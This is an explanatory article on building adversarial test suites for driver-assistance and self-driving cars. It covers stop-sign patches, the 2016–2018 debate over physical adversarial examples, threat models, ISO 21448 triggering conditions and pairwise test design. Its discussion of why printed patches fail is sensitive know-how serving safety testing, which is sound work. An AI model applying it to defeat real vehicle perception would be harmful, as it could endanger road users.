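# Adversarial Test Suites for Deployed Safety-Critical AI: Designing Tests That Hold Up in the Field

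## What an adversarial test suite for a deployed system is

An adversarial test suite is a fixed set of deliberately difficult objects, scenes and situations that engineers present to an AI system to find out how it fails. The systems that matter here are driver-assistance and self-driving software, drones and mobile robots, which are already in use and can hurt people when they fail. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes as inputs that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err.

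For testing, it is more useful to define an adversarial example slightly more broadly, as any input that someone chose or built to make an AI system fail. The academic literature often adds that people should not be able to notice the change to the input. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), for instance, describes the alterations as imperceptible to human eyes. A test suite can drop that condition, because if a sticker makes a car drive through a stop sign, the failure matters whether or not a pedestrian would have noticed the sticker.

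### The stop sign, the patch and the car

Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign, and someone has stuck a printed patch on the sign. The patch's pattern was computed to make the car's software fail to report a stop sign. The patch is an artifact, the physical object that carries the adversarial example. The system under test is that exact car, including its camera, other hardware and current software version. Strictly, a software update makes it a different system under test.

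A test case consists of an artifact, such as the patch, or a scripted situation, together with the conditions in which testers present it and a rule for deciding pass or fail. For the stop sign, testers might put the patch on a 30-inch sign beside a dry road at midday, have the car approach at 20 mph, and pass it if it halts before the line. ISO (2025), the international standards body, asks for much the same in ISO 34505, its standard on driving scenarios, where a test case has an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and an expected result. The conditions should normally lie inside the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, lighting and speeds for which the system is meant to work. Engineers in the car industry call this the operational design domain, which ISO (2023) covers in ISO 34503.

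The basic score is the attack success rate, the share of frames or runs in which the intended failure occurs. The unit matters because missing the sign in 85% of video frames is a different result from driving through it on 85% of approaches. Detectors also miss clean signs, so the score needs a benign baseline, the failure rate under the same conditions without the patch. The attack gain is the attack success rate minus this baseline.

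How someone builds the patch depends on their access to the model. With white-box access they have its architecture and parameters, and can calculate which changes to the pattern push the output towards an error. With black-box access they can only observe outputs. An outside tester of a commercial car often has only black-box access, and may see nothing except what the car does. Testers usually get around this with a surrogate, a model they can access that stands in for the target. In one procedure OpenAI describes, the tester sends chosen inputs to the target, trains a model to imitate its answers, builds adversarial examples against the imitation, and then tries them on the target. Terminology for cases between white-box and black-box is less settled. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge of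 the system, while *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses it for attacks that carry examples over from one model to another. NIST, the US standards agency, maintains a reference taxonomy of the field (2025), but it's safest to state what access the tester had.

### From scene to action

The patch can affect the brakes only through a series of steps. First, a sensor, here a camera, captures the sign as a few hundred or a few thousand pixels. A model then tries to detect objects in the image. Tracking software links the detections from frame to frame, so the system can keep track of the sign even if the model misses it in one frame. A planner combines the tracked objects with any other data the car has, such as a map or readings from lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and chooses a manoeuvre. The car's movement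 then changes what the camera records next. A test that includes this feedback is called a closed-loop test.

The model step can use a classifier or a detector, and the difference between them caused much of the early confusion. A classifier returns one label for an image, while a detector has to find objects in a whole scene as well as name them. YOLO v2, a detector used in many of the early experiments, divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid, proposes five boxes for each cell, and keeps a box only if its score passes a threshold. To hide a stop sign from YOLO v2, a patch must keep the stop-sign score below that threshold in every box, wherever the sign appears in the image.

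Any step in the pipeline can weaken an adversarial patch. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that, in experiments, object tracking made a driving pipeline harder to attack, although carefully built examples still succeeded.

### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial examples still fool a classifier when seen through a camera. Until then, researchers had fed altered pixels straight into the model. Kurakin's team printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and ran the pictures through Inception v3, a standard image classifier. With their simplest method, which changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255, the classifier got about 64% of the photographed images wrong. It also got 20% of the photographed clean images wrong, so the attack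 raised the error rate by about 43 percentage points.

They also measured a "destruction rate", the share of working adversarial images that stop working after printing and photographing. The more refined methods did badly on this measure. One defeated the classifier on 99% of digital images but only 40% after printing, against a baseline of 29%. They attributed this to the refined methods' reliance on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. The test conditions were also gentle, with indoor light and the camera pointing roughly straight at the page.

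The view from a moving car changes as it approaches a sign. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, using small signs at short range to stand in for real ones a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by one method, compared with 65% of clean signs. At 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack no longer had a measurable effect. They then fixed larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign and drove a car towards them. In the one clear error, the detector labelled a sign a sports ball for two frames. They argued that a planner taking a majority vote over recent frames would still stop the car. Distance did not remove the effect in every test. Signs with a coarser pattern, designed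 to fool a classifier, were relatively more effective at 1.5 metres, where the detector found 7% of them, compared with 30% of clean signs.

Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, published by OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile, since enlarging one by a factor of 1.002 was enough to restore the right label. But he showed that if the search for an adversarial pattern covers many random sizes and rotations at once, the resulting pattern still fools the classifier across them. He demonstrated this with a picture of a cat, which left open whether the method would also work on road signs.

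In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a sign classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The classifier did so in all 15 stationary tests, each at a different combination of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the sampled frames from a car approaching at no more than 20 mph. It made no errors on clean signs. The weak point was that the researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand before classifying it.

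Lu, Sibai and colleagues addressed that point in October 2017 in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other group's pictures and videos, and both found the stickered signs about as well as real ones. They explained that cropping tightly and resizing removes most of the variation in size and slant that a moving camera produces. A detector draws its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern lands in a different place each time. The sticker group's own check gives this some support, because with partly random crops the rate for the intended wrong label fell from 100% to 70% on average. Lu and his co-authors claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

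By December 2017, both sides had shown altered signs that could fool a detector in the physical world. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) describes three signs that all worked when pasted digitally into video. When printed, two worked only occasionally, while the third, which had by far the most extreme pattern, worked fairly often. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reports stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO until the camera was close. The same group's fuller study, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), reports that stickers fooled the detector in 85% of frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors.

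I hesitate to name a winner, and the later papers don't support one. The sceptics were right about the signs that existed in mid-2017 and about hand cropping, but their guess that a sign able to fool detectors might be impossible was disproved about two months later. After 2018 it made little sense to ask whether physical adversarial examples exist. It was more useful to ask about the operational envelope of a given artifact, which is the range of distances, angles and other conditions in which it works. Neither side had tested a product, and results on commercial cars came later. The detectors they tested were general-purpose ones, and the stop sign was the only traffic sign they could detect, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023). The sticker group had also conceded, in a statement quoted by UC San Diego CSE, that real self-driving cars might not be vulnerable.

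### What "it transfers" can mean

Much of the argument was about whether an effect in one setting would carry over to another. Researchers call this transfer, but they use the word for several different claims.

Surrogate models are useful because a patch built against one model can also work on another, which is called model-to-model transfer. How well a patch transfers can vary by setting. In the 2018 study, posters built for YOLO v2 also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of laboratory frames, but in only 40.2% of outdoor frames.

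Kurakin tested whether digital attacks still work after being printed and photographed. This transfer from digital to physical can fail in both directions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing experiment with a newer phone. Ordinary digital attacks stopped working once printed, a worse result than Kurakin's, while attacks tuned for print worked well on paper but poorly as files. A tester who discards every pattern that fails on screen could therefore throw away attacks that work in print.

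A patch that works in a rendered street may also fail to transfer from simulation to reality because the renderer leaves something out. Eykholt and colleagues gave this concern as their reason for including photographs of real signs in the calculation instead of relying only on simulated changes of view.

Test results may also fail to transfer from one site to another. The December 2017 experiments by Lu and colleagues include a striking but small example. At close range, with trees behind the sign, Faster R-CNN missed the brighter print of their most extreme sign in all 7 frames. With sky behind it, the same detector found that print in 22 of 24 frames.

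Moving from component to system changes the definition of failure. At component level the tester judges one model's output, such as whether the detector reported a stop sign in a given frame, whereas at system level the tester judges the whole product, such as whether the car stopped. One result does not determine the other. The car may still stop after the detector misses several frames in a row, because a tracker may keep track of the sign through those frames. Conversely, Eykholt and colleagues noted that a detector that finds the sign only from a few feet away has probably found it too late for safe braking, even though the last frames count as correct.

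A claim that a patch "transfers" from YOLO v2 to a production car involves a different model, a whole system instead of a component, and usually a different site. If the patch fails on the car, the tester can't tell from that result alone which change caused the failure.

### Why ordinary testing is no substitute

A self-driving car needs adversarial tests even if it has driven millions of miles and its models score well on held-out images, because both methods sample what is common. One classifier tested by Eykholt and colleagues recognised 99.4% of their own 181 ordinary stop-sign photographs, but their stickers still made it read a stop sign as a speed limit in 80% of stationary tests. Lu and colleagues explained that adversarial examples must be very rare among naturally occurring images, or the classifier could not score well, yet there can be one close to almost any given image. Adding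 random noise isn't a reliable way to find them either. Kurakin and colleagues note that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

Test mileage can also miss rare conditions. If a hard condition turned up once in a million encounters with stop signs, a fleet would need about three million encounters for a 95% chance of meeting it even once. A sticker placed as an attack has no natural frequency, because it appears when somebody decides to put it there. Some hard inputs can be found by selecting real examples, without computing an attack. *ShapeShifter* (2018) shows hand-picked real stop signs with graffiti, stickers or foreign lettering that a standard detector misread and a person would not. An average score over thousands of images hides such cases.

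Because the test cases are chosen for being hard, a car that fails 60% of them does not have a 60% accident rate. Estimating its accident rate requires at least two more numbers that the suite does not provide: how often the car meets such conditions on the road, and how often failing in them leads to harm. ISO 34505 likewise lists a scenario's frequency and its criticality as separate criteria.

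The second number may be well below one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of stop signs that the wind has blown over or that were never put up. A self-driving car has to cope with those anyway, so its designers must already plan for a sign the detector does not report. Whether a particular car meets this requirement still has to be tested.

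## Choosing the failures and conditions to test

Building a suite starts with a harm someone could suffer. A team that starts from its existing artifacts tends to test whatever is easy to print, and may never ask whether a failed test means anyone would get hurt. To turn a harm into a test, the team has to define the hazard, the system behaviour that causes it, who or what could trigger that behaviour and under which conditions, and what counts as a pass.

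### From a missed stop to a test specification

Suppose a car does not stop at a stop sign. The harm is an injury to someone in the crossing traffic or on the crosswalk, and the hazard is the car entering the junction while they are there. The behaviour that creates the hazard is crossing the stop line without stopping first. A specification that names this behaviour applies whether the car misses the sign, reads it as a speed limit, finds it too late or assigns it to a side road. Specifying "the detector misses the sign" would cover only the first of these. An outside tester can also check the car's behaviour without seeing the detector's output.

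Several things could trigger this behaviour. Somebody could stick a computed patch on the sign, spray paint over it or cover it with a bag. A branch could grow across it, or low sun behind it could wash out the camera image. These triggers belong in separate test cases because they differ in how often they occur and in what a well-designed car could do about them.

The conditions come from the operating domain. Nobody can list every driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, so the first requirement is to cover the essential ones. Approach speed is essential here because it helps determine whether the car can stop in time. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s². At v metres per second, it needs 0.5v + v²/6 metres to stop, which is about 11 m at 15 mph, 26 m at 25 mph and 49 m at 35 mph. A patch that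 hides the sign until the car is 20 m away therefore leaves room for a gentle stop at 15 mph, but not at 25 or 35 mph.

To pass, the car must stop completely before the line without the driver touching the brake. This rule would be unfair if a bag covered the sign. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) requires that a critical test case be possible for the vehicle to handle, and a car cannot identify a covered sign that is missing from its map. A better rule for that case is that the car must not hit a crossing vehicle that an attentive driver would have avoided.

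Test engineers distinguish three kinds of scenario. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the use of parameter ranges to PEGASUS, a project on testing highly automated driving. The table below gives a logical scenario for the stop sign and the values a team might pick from it. The numbers are illustrative.

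| Parameter | Range | Values to test |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 30-inch stop sign, clean or altered | Clean; with the printed patch; with a branch across a third of it |
| Approach speed | 15 to 35 mph | 15, 25 and 35 mph |
| Light | Day and night | Midday; low sun behind the sign; night with low beams |
| Road shape | Straight or gently curved | Straight; left bend; right bend |
| Sign's distance from the lane | 1 to 5 m | 1, 3 and 5 m |
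| Road surface | Dry | Dry |
| Car ahead | None | None |

The last row matters because if a car ahead stops at the line, the car under test will probably stop behind it, and the testers will not learn whether the car under test detected the sign.

Ranges that suit one hazard may not suit another. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate in six scenarios and found that a single limit for all six was stricter than necessary for four of them.

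### How far to plan for a determined attacker

Computed patches take skill and time to make, so a team has to decide how much of its suite to devote to them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer and his co-authors argued that research on defences had mostly assumed an implausible attacker, who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, whereas a subtle patch may have no effect on the car. Gilmer's group looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes no human could detect, and found none.

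They asked researchers to state what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. For the stop sign, the attacker wants any failure to stop, may know nothing about the software and can alter the sign in almost any way. The defender moves first, because the car is already on sale. They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and hopes that the model will get an ordinary input wrong. Testers can apply this idea with little effort by including real signs that the car has missed before.

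In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. The gradients in the title are the calculations behind white-box attacks. They found no incidents caused by adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. They then examined about 9,000 web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest contained decades-old tricks.

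Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include all the resources an attack requires, which researchers rarely estimate. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money. Researchers often count queries to the target instead, but that count can be misleading. In one phishing contest, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

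Work on other deployed systems supports the same conclusion. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on full access to systems with millions of users, concludes that the adversarial examples researchers usually study are not a significant concern in deployment. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) sorts published "real-world" attacks partly by whether anyone would have a motive to carry them out. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence that an intruder has ever used gradients.

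There is some evidence on how hard it is to attack stop signs. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz rebuilt a published method for making sign patches. The published success rate, measured over simulated changes of view, was 77.53%. It fell to an average of 54.97% under other simulated changes, and to between 7% and 18% when they combined changes in brightness, colour and perspective with slight errors in placing and printing the patch. On a real stop sign in their laboratory, a small shift of the camera could decide whether the patch worked. They concluded that such attacks on real roads would take significant resources and knowledge. But much of their own effort went into programming around gaps in the published method, and the effort required can fall quickly once somebody releases better tools.

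One reason to run worst-case tests is that attackers adapt. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, and reports bypassing seven of nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Attackers don't need gradients to find a weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever works best.

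Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, added a partial dissent to their paper. He argued that for security it matters whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and that these properties can matter more than the number of errors. This is especially relevant to cars, because thousands of them can run the same software and share the same weakness. Goodfellow also thought it usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present or never present. In one comparison in the paper, a hardened model was worth its extra mistakes on ordinary images only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

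The 7.1% figure also shows why the critics' argument is weaker against testing than against defences. Hardening a model can make it worse at recognising ordinary signs, which is a poor trade-off if attacks are rare. Testing the same model with a patch takes track time but doesn't change its accuracy. The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence against such attacks on roads than in phishing, because an investigator could easily mistake a computed sticker for ordinary vandalism. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some real attackers may compute gradients, although they cannot yet prove it.

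The critics are probably right that an attacker would first try painting, bagging or removing a stop sign, so a stop-sign suite should begin with those cases. It can then include a smaller number of computed patches, reported separately, to look for repeatable weaknesses that crude tampering would not reveal.

### Ordinary objects that defeat a system

A malicious artifact is one that somebody made or placed to cause a failure, but an ordinary object can cause the same failure unintentionally. The track test may look the same for both, but a team can estimate how often ordinary objects turn up, and the police can't solve the problem by removing them.

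The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, found an example in high-visibility clothing. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes track tests of automatic pedestrian braking in the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing its path. The researchers left the crosswalk unlit, lit it to 10 lux, or lit it to 20 lux, the US federal recommendation. They dressed the dummy in black, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or white.

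The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester avoided it in every run but one. The table gives the average speed reduction for the CR-V and the CX-5 with low-beam headlights.

| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black | Black with reflective strips | Reflective jacket | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
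| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, unlit | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

Black clothing is the benign baseline here. At 20 lux, the CX-5 cut its speed by 84% for black clothing but did not slow at all when the strips were added. On the unlit crosswalk, the CR-V did not slow for the black outfit either, so those runs cannot show whether the strips made anything worse. Conditions in which the system already fails completely are therefore poor choices for testing an artifact's effect.

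Reflective strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a person, but David Kidd, who led the study, thought the moving strips had probably confounded the cars' sensors. IIHS could not say why, and three models are too few to show how common the problem is. The American motoring organisation AAA later studied road workers' high-visibility clothing in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the vehicle.

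### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

The cars in the IIHS tests failed although no one reported a fault in them. The car industry covers such cases in ISO 21448, its standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts it with ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. A light sensor that has lost sensitivity falls under ISO 26262, while ISO 21448 applies when airborne droplets scatter the light and push a working sensor to its limits. Some cases involve both standards, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside.

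ISO 21448 attributes such a failure to a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit in the system's specification or performance, and a triggering condition in the surroundings that exposes it. For the CX-5, the reflective strips would be the triggering condition, and the insufficiency would be whatever keeps its software or sensors from treating the moving strips as a person. The Forester stopped in all but one run with the same strips, so they triggered little or nothing there. Triggering conditions are therefore specific to the system under test, and a team that borrows a list of them from another product needs to check it again.

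Engineers following the standard look first for insufficiencies and then for the conditions that trigger them. They must also keep monitoring the system after release, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The standard classifies scenarios by whether engineers already know about them and whether they are safe. Unknown, unsafe scenarios are the hardest to test for, and automated search is one way to find them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) does this for a simulated robot by generating layouts with clutter, blocked views or narrow passages and flagging any in which the robot breaks a safety limit.

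The standard also affects how a team sets its pass rules. An acceptance criterion states what level of risk is reasonable, and a validation target is a value engineers use to argue that the system meets that criterion. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a lidar study, found no earlier work on whether a target met under one condition also holds under another. Until someone shows that it does, a team should not count a pass at midday as evidence that the system would pass at night.

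### How the sensors change the suite

Two cars that do the same job can need different test suites. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) compares Tesla's cars, which have 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar, with Waymo's latest robotaxis, which have 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. Using a printed patch against a camera takes little skill, but interfering with a lidar takes a calibrated laser. The choice of tests also depends on how the car combines its sensor data. Gupta and Passerone explain that if the car merges the raw data early, a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the shared picture. A car that keeps each sensor's results separate until the end can compare them more easily. A suite for a car with several sensors should therefore include cases that disturb one sensor and cases that disturb two at once.

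A test suite designed for single-camera systems might leave out objects with repeated patterns, which can mislead stereo cameras. A stereo system compares the images from two cameras and calculates an object's distance from how far the object shifts between them. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, repeated patterns make this ambiguous because several places in one image look like the same place in the other. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), such patterns misled several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models about distance. The researchers stress that ordinary objects such as striped fences can do the same. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (2026), Zhao, Huai and colleagues also fooled stereo models with physical objects.

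A repeated pattern alone does not always fool a stereo model. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports a test in which the model estimated the distance to a patch with a simple repeated pattern as 7.1 m, when the patch was 7 m away. A suite for a stereo system should therefore include the fences, railings and shutters common in its operating domain and measure the distance error for each, instead of assuming that every stripe is dangerous. It should also test for obstacles that seem too close, because these can make a car brake hard for no reason, and a suite that checks only whether the car stops would score that as a success.

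Many high-dynamic-range cameras, which keep detail in both bright and dark parts of a scene, take several exposures in quick succession and merge them. This works only if the light stays steady between exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) found that rapidly changing light could leave the merged picture too dark, too bright or otherwise degraded, and that the effect differed across eight camera platforms. Ordinary LED flicker can also interfere with these cameras. The study did not cover cameras that capture the whole range of brightness in a single shot. Before adding flickering signs and warning lights to a suite, a team needs to know which design its camera uses, and it should run those cases on the exact camera and settings in the product.

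### Covering combinations without testing all of them

Each new parameter multiplies the number of possible tests, but testing parameters one at a time can give the wrong answer. On the unlit crosswalk, the CX-5 slowed by 53% for the reflective jacket and 30% for black clothing. At 20 lux, it slowed by 62% for the jacket and 84% for black clothing, so whether the jacket helped depended on the lighting. *WM-Cov* (2026), which measures how well a set of simulated driving tests covers the possibilities, counts pairs of features because driving failures often come from interactions.

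A pairwise design includes every pair of values at least once without including every full combination. The stop-sign table has four conditions (speed, light, road shape and distance from the lane) with three values each, which makes 81 combinations. Nine of them are enough to cover every pair.

| Setup | Speed | Light | Road | Sign's distance from lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 mph | Midday | Straight | 1 m |
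| 2 | 15 mph | Low sun | Left bend | 3 m |
| 3 | 15 mph | Night | Right bend | 5 m |
| 4 | 25 mph | Midday | Left bend | 5 m |
| 5 | 25 mph | Low sun | Right bend | 1 m |
| 6 | 25 mph | Night | Straight | 3 m |
| 7 | 35 mph | Midday | Right bend | 3 m |
| 8 | 35 mph | Low sun | Straight | 5 m |
| 9 | 35 mph | Night | Left bend | 1 m |

Four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 54 combinations to cover. Each setup covers six of them, so the design needs at least nine setups.

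The state of the sign is best kept out of this design. If it were a fifth column, the patch would appear in some setups and the clean sign in others, so the testers would have no benign baseline for the patch under the same conditions. They can instead run each of the nine setups once with the clean sign, once with the patched sign and once with the sign behind a branch. That takes 27 runs instead of the 243 needed to test every combination, and it gives a direct comparison in each setup. Estimating a failure rate would require repeating these runs.

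Pairwise designs can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. The nine setups include only 36 of the 108 three-way combinations, and covering them all would take at least 27 setups. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends two-way or three-way coverage of the influential factors, along with tests at both ends of each range. A team could use three-way coverage in simulation and keep the pairwise set for the track. When the system fails in one of the setups, testers still have to change one condition at a time to find out which ones contributed.

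*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of combinatorial testing a cornerstone technique for driving scenarios. The technique's main weakness, which *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* also raises, is that it offers no systematic way to decide what coverage is meaningful. It can only combine the values that somebody put in the table. The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" night-time rating on that test. Testing every combination of speed and lighting with that outfit would not have revealed the problem with reflective strips.

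## Why laboratory examples lose or change their effect in the field

Many test artifacts that work on a computer have no effect on a car. Printing, daylight, viewing distance, and the camera's recording and processing all alter a patch designed to hide a stop sign before it reaches the car's model. If the car stops anyway, the testers need to know why the patch failed, because a better printer can fix a poor print but won't help if the model ignores the pattern, in which case they need a different patch.

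Testers can find out which stage changes an adversarial example's effect by varying one stage at a time and holding the rest fixed. They should put the clean sign through the same changes to get the benign baseline. Published comparisons often change several stages at once. *DAP* (Guesmi, 2024) reports success rates of up to 82% for a clothing patch in digital tests and 65% in physical ones. But the digital tests used the detector YOLOv7 and the physical tests used YOLOv3-tiny on smart cameras, so nobody can tell how much of the 17-point drop came from the print, the camera or the detector.

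### Printing and material

A screen mixes coloured light and a printer layers ink, so some colours in a digital file have no exact match on paper. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much this weakens adversarial patches. They computed patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, and printed them on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. Two standard detectors gave the unpatched objects an average confidence score of 0.97 out of 1. The score fell to 0.66 when the researchers pasted the patches into the images digitally, but only to 0.90 when they stuck printed patches on the objects and photographed them from half a metre. Printing and photographing the patches removed more than three-quarters of their effect.

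The team also photographed three printed patches with a stereo camera, an iPhone 16 and a dash camera, and compared the images with the original files. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed, but this includes pixels that changed by only one brightness level. The largest change in any one pixel averaged 221 levels out of a possible 255, but other pixels may have changed much less. When the differences across all pixels were combined, the phone's error was about a quarter smaller than that of the other two cameras. All three cameras captured the same prints, so some of the apparent printing error probably comes from the camera.

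If printing is the problem, the patch works as a digital file, but the printed version fails everywhere, even close up in uniform light. To check, a tester can scan the print on a flatbed scanner and paste the result into the digital image where the original patch worked. If the scan fails there, printing caused the failure. A scan does not reveal gloss, however, and glossy vinyl can reflect the sky and wash out the pattern at some angles. A tester can check for this by tilting a plain grey sheet of the same material in front of the camera.

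### Light

The colour a camera records depends on the light as well as the ink. Low sun reddens the whole patch, and the shadow of a branch can split it into a bright part and a dark part. When light affects the attack, its success rate usually drifts over the day while nothing else changes. To separate the effect of the light from that of the patch, testers can keep the camera and the sign's position fixed and alternate between the patched and clean signs every few minutes. Otherwise they may compare a patched sign at dusk with a clean sign at noon.

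Tests under laboratory lighting can miss how daylight changes a patch's effect. Biton's group tested projected patches at 100, 200 and 400 lux, found no significant effect of room light, and called the method robust to varying lighting. But 400 lux is roughly the level in an office, and daylight often exceeds 10,000 lux. Sunlight washes out a projected pattern but makes a printed one brighter.

### Distance, angle and the sensor

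Suppose a camera records a 60-degree view in 1,920 pixels across. A 30-inch stop sign near the middle of the picture is about 127 pixels wide at 10 m, 63 at 20 m and 32 at 40 m. A detail 1 cm wide on the patch covers 1.7 pixels at 10 m but only 0.4 at 40 m. Once a detail is smaller than a pixel, the sensor averages it with its surroundings, and only the broad areas of colour remain. Viewing the sign from an angle loses more detail, because from 60 degrees to one side it appears half as wide.

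Designers usually simulate distance by shrinking the patch in software. Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, found that this leaves out three real effects. Air scatters light, the camera's optical filter and sensor blur the image, and the camera's own software then adjusts colour and sharpness. They model the effect of the air on a colour *c* seen from distance *d* as

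*c* · e^(−β*d*) + *s* · (1 − e^(−β*d*)),

where *s* is the colour of the sky and β depends on how hazy the air is. The contrast between two colours on a patch therefore shrinks by the factor e^(−β*d*). Over the distances that matter for a stop sign, clear air does very little. If visibility means the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, then a visibility of 10 km leaves 98% of the contrast at 40 m, while fog with a visibility of 200 m leaves 46%. On a clear day, blur is the likelier cause of a failure at long range.

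Cheng's group also found that near and far views need different broad patterns, so improving a patch at one distance can weaken it at another. In testing, such a patch would work only within a certain range of distances. To find the cause, the tester can take a close photograph and shrink it until the sign is the same size as in a real distant photograph. If the shrunken photograph fools the detector and the distant one does not, the air, the blur or the camera's processing is responsible. If neither fools it, the pattern is probably too small to work at that distance. To test angles, photographing the sign from the side is safer than pasting a flat patch into a picture of a slanted sign, which can get the perspective wrong.

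Distance can also make a patch seem more effective than it is. Biton and his co-authors projected patches onto a 33 cm model car in 81 laboratory runs. The median cut in the detector's confidence rose from 0.65% at half a metre to 16% at 1 m and 77% at 1.5 m, and they concluded that greater distance helped the attack within this range. But beyond 1.5 m the detector missed the car even without a patch, so at 1.5 m it may already have been close to missing the car, and a small disturbance could have had a large effect.

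Two pictures of the same scene differ even when nothing moves. Biton's team took four pictures of an unchanged indoor scene with each of the same three cameras, at 30-second intervals. On average, 78% of pixels changed from one picture to the next, ranging from 68% in one pair of phone pictures to 90% in one pair from the stereo camera. The largest change in a single pixel averaged 75 levels. The exposure or room light can drift in 30 seconds, so these figures probably overstate the difference between successive video frames, which are a fraction of a second apart. If this variation affects the detector, its answer will change between frames while the car and the sign stand still. Recording a few hundred frames from a parked car will show how often this happens. If the answer changes under these conditions, the patch is close to the edge of its operational envelope.

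### The camera's image processing

A camera's image signal processor fills in missing colours, removes noise, corrects the white balance and adjusts the contrast before the model receives a picture. According to *All You Need is RAW* (2021), the hardware versions of these processors are proprietary and their behaviour is unknown to the user. Noise removal might erase part of an adversarial pattern, but a tester usually can't calculate in advance what a particular camera will do.

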